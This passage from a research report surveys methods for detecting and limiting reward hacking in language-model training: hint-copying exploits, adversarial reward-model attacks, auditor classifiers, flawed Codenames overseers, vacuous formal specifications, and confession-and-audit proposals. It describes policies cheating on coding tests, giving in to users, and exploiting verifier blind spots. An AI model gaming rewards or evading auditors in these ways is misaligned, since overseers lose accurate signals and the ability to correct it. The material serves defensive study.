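The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair and at least one error before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples that included copying. The results table gives averages on new prompts after 20 rounds, over five runs.

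| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without the projection P, auditing every accepted answer | 99.7% | 98.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers required an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85 percent with the projection and 66 percent without it.

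These results are encouraging, and they fit Egashira and colleagues' runs with an occasional perfect verifier, but the test was easy. The policy had one dominant trick, so a few dozen labels were enough to show what to avoid. The wrong programs in Zhang's study of leaky tests were nearly all different from one another, and labels for some of them might not help identify the rest. The number of audits could also grow quickly. The small run used 72 audits for 320 answers. At that rate, a run of 128,000 answers, the size of the largest arithmetic runs, would need about 29,000 audits. At ten minutes each, the time that Wen and colleagues' reviewers had for a program, those audits would take 4,800 hours. Larger runs may need audits for a smaller fraction of answers, but no one has measured this.

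The audits were also always right, so the experiments don't test mistaken labels. An auditor who can't recognise some errors will label them correct, and the correction won't target them. It may even make them more common, as the patch did in the earlier two-filter example. Errors she misses become rarer only if the weight changes that suppress visible errors happen to suppress them too.

### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

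Engineers can also train a model to attack the reward, then use what it finds to repair the reward. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. The attacker's reward was the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's, provided the first score was above that of an ordinary answer. The second reward model replaces the person who would otherwise label the answers.

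The attacks exposed crude faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Four people compared the attacks with ordinary answers and agreed that the attack was worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases. Judge models sometimes missed faults that people noticed. Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent of the attacks on the reward model that gave high scores to gibberish.

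To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and retrained it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train two to three times longer before quality fell, although their best quality improved only slightly. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

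An attack that no longer works is weak evidence that the reward is sound, because this attacker can find only errors on which the two reward models disagree. In the simulated experiments, the two models were trained on the same data in a different order, so they probably shared many faults. Disagreement was also informative only when it was extreme. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss an answer that every reward model overrates.

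*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* keeps the defence running while the policy trains. A hacker tries to earn a high score from a fixed reward model without alerting an auditor, a small classifier that judges answers using the reward model's internal activity. The auditor learns from good answers, which people preferred and which were checked against a measure of the truth for each task, and from bad answers produced by the hacker. The method selects bad answers that outscore the preferred answer and differ unusually from the rejected answer in the internal activity they produce in the reward model. Once trained, the auditor stays fixed, and the method uses its estimate that an answer is genuine to scale down the reward for suspicious answers.

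The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of figures is how often the model gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer, and the second is how often it cheated on coding tests.

| Training | Gave in to the user | Cheated on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
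| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward scaled by the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The auditor did better than retraining the reward model on answers from the same hacker, and the policy stayed almost as helpful as with the ordinary reward. Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs and needed access to the reward model's internal activity, which developers won't have if they rent a judge model from another company.

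Much of the auditor's information was already inside the reward model but missing from its final score. Among high-scoring answers, genuine ones and exploits had nearly the same average reward, 0.91 and 0.89, but the auditor gave them average scores of 0.89 and 0.21. The auditor can't recover a distinction that the reward model never learned, and the researchers say that failures caused by faults in the preference data may need other remedies. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit was little better than chance at detecting some others. Auditors trained on flattery and on padded answers scored 0.58 and 0.55 at detecting cheating on tests, where 0.5 is chance.

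### Matching the help to the flaw

A developer may also bring in reviewers with different training, tools or evidence. This can achieve little when the reviewers make the same mistakes, as the earlier calculations of effective votes and Zhou's panel of three judges show. Help works better when it supplies what the first reviewer lacks, as when Zhou made a judge commit to its own answer before comparing.

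An experiment with a simplified version of the word game Codenames makes the match between help and flaw explicit. A policy built on Llama-2-7B sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it hits a bad word, and the true score is the number of good words it guesses first. The overseer, which supplies the reward, is also a program, so the researchers could give it precise flaws:

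- A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words.
- A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words.
- A biased overseer looks at every word but underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue.

They compared three forms of oversight. In the simplest, the overseer estimates the score by itself. In the second, the policy also names the good words it expects the clue to bring out, and the overseer checks whether any bad word would come before them. In the third, a critic model names a bad word that it thinks would come first, and the overseer checks only that claim.

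As a harder test of each arrangement, the researchers also ran versions that gave the policy extra reward for outputs that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless overseer did. The table gives the true scores from those runs. A policy with a flawless overseer working alone scored 3.29.

| Overseer's flaw | Overseer alone | Policy names its targets | Critic names an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
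| Lazy | 2.71 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

When the policy names its targets, the overseer no longer has to go through the good words, so laziness stops mattering. With a critic, it doesn't have to go through the bad words either, so negligence also stops mattering. Both results follow from how the researchers wrote the programs. In the training runs, the negligent overseer working alone scored the policy at 4.00 when its true score was 1.73.

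Neither form of help removes the bias, because the overseer still makes the final comparison with its faulty sense of similarity. With a biased overseer, scores were higher with help than without, but still well below those reached with a flawless overseer. A policy that finds an output in the blind region has found this kind of error. The reviewer has looked at the relevant fact and misjudged it, so pointing it out again won't correct her.

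The critic reduced the overseer's work from about nine comparisons per clue to just over two, but those runs had twice as many training steps, and each step took more computation because two models were learning. The game also suits critics because the strongest objection names the bad word that really would come first, so a critic can't make an unfair objection stronger than the fair one. In real reviews, a critic can raise a persuasive objection to correct work.

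### Proofs, and what they prove

Formal proof is the strongest example of a check that doesn't depend on the writer's ability to follow the work. In a proof language such as Lean, the policy writes every step in a form a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if each step follows. The writer can therefore rely on a proof even if it runs to thousands of lines that no one has read. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey arguing that training on checkable rewards effectively eliminates reward hacking, because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

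A proof assistant's kernel checks the proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Suppose an engineer wants the second-largest distinct number in a list, but asks for a proof that a program returns the second item after sorting the list from largest to smallest. A program that doesn't skip repeated numbers meets this requirement for every list with at least two items, so the policy can prove it correct. The proof covers the inputs that a finite set of tests would miss, but it doesn't reveal that the program returns 7 instead of 3 for [7, 7, 3], because the engineer left the word "distinct" out of the requirement.

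Errors of this kind are common. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 2026 audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, meaning their assumptions could never all hold. Anything follows from such assumptions, so a policy can earn full marks with an empty proof. Faults in the software around the proof checker also let incorrect work pass. Other statements were impossible to prove, which lowers scores but gives a policy nothing to exploit.

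Formal checking greatly reduces the reward errors that the writer cannot see, but does not eliminate them. She has to judge a statement of perhaps a few lines instead of a long proof or program, and she can do so before training, when no policy has searched it for weak points. This helps less if a model also translates the problem into formal language. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct, so about one in six was wrong. A policy that wrote its own formal statements could earn reward by proving an easier statement than the one its developers intended.

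Writing precise statements and checking them takes work, and for some tasks it isn't possible. A company can state formally what a sorting program should do, but no one knows how to state formally what makes an essay good or a housing policy fair.

### Appeals, confessions and random audits

Some failures happen because the necessary information exists but never reaches the reward. For example, Liu and colleagues couldn't get their gold judge to mark down fake refusals. One proposal for fixing such failures treats the whole training process as an institution like a legal system, with several parties that check one another and a way to appeal to a higher judge.

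First, the policy would be able to appeal a faulty task. If a task is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing, cheating may be the only way to earn reward. The policy could instead stop and submit evidence of the fault, along with a probability that the judge will uphold the appeal. Its reward for the appeal would be reduced by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if upheld, 0 if not), so reporting its actual estimate would minimize the expected penalty. If its estimate is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.57.

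After each attempt, the policy would write a confession listing anything it did to exploit the reward. An accurate confession would earn reward even if the policy had cheated. The policy would also estimate how likely the verifier was to have caught each exploit. A confessed exploit with a low estimate would point the engineers to an error they hadn't seen. The verifier would keep an archive of past exploits. If its verdict conflicted with a confession, the case would go to a stronger judge and, if necessary, to a person.

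A confession can reveal only what the policy can identify as cheating. The coding policy that mishandles repeated numbers classifies its program as correct, so its confession would omit the error. Training on confessions could also encourage cheating, since the same weights produce both the confessions and the work, and a policy that learns to predict what the verifier misses may learn to exploit it.

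The proposal therefore includes random audits even when the verifier finds no problem and the confession reports none. Suppose the stronger judge examines 1 percent of a run of 128,000 outputs, and an exploit appears in one output in 300. The audit will include about four examples, which is enough to catch the exploit, but only if the judge can recognise it.

No one has tested the full system, and the resources it would need are unknown. Each extra judge needs computing power, and the last one in the chain needs human time. The author accepts that the system can't eliminate reward hacking, because no part of it has a guaranteed source of truth. A policy and its verifier could learn to overlook the same part of a specification. Neither would then report a problem, and anyone else would see the case only through a random audit.
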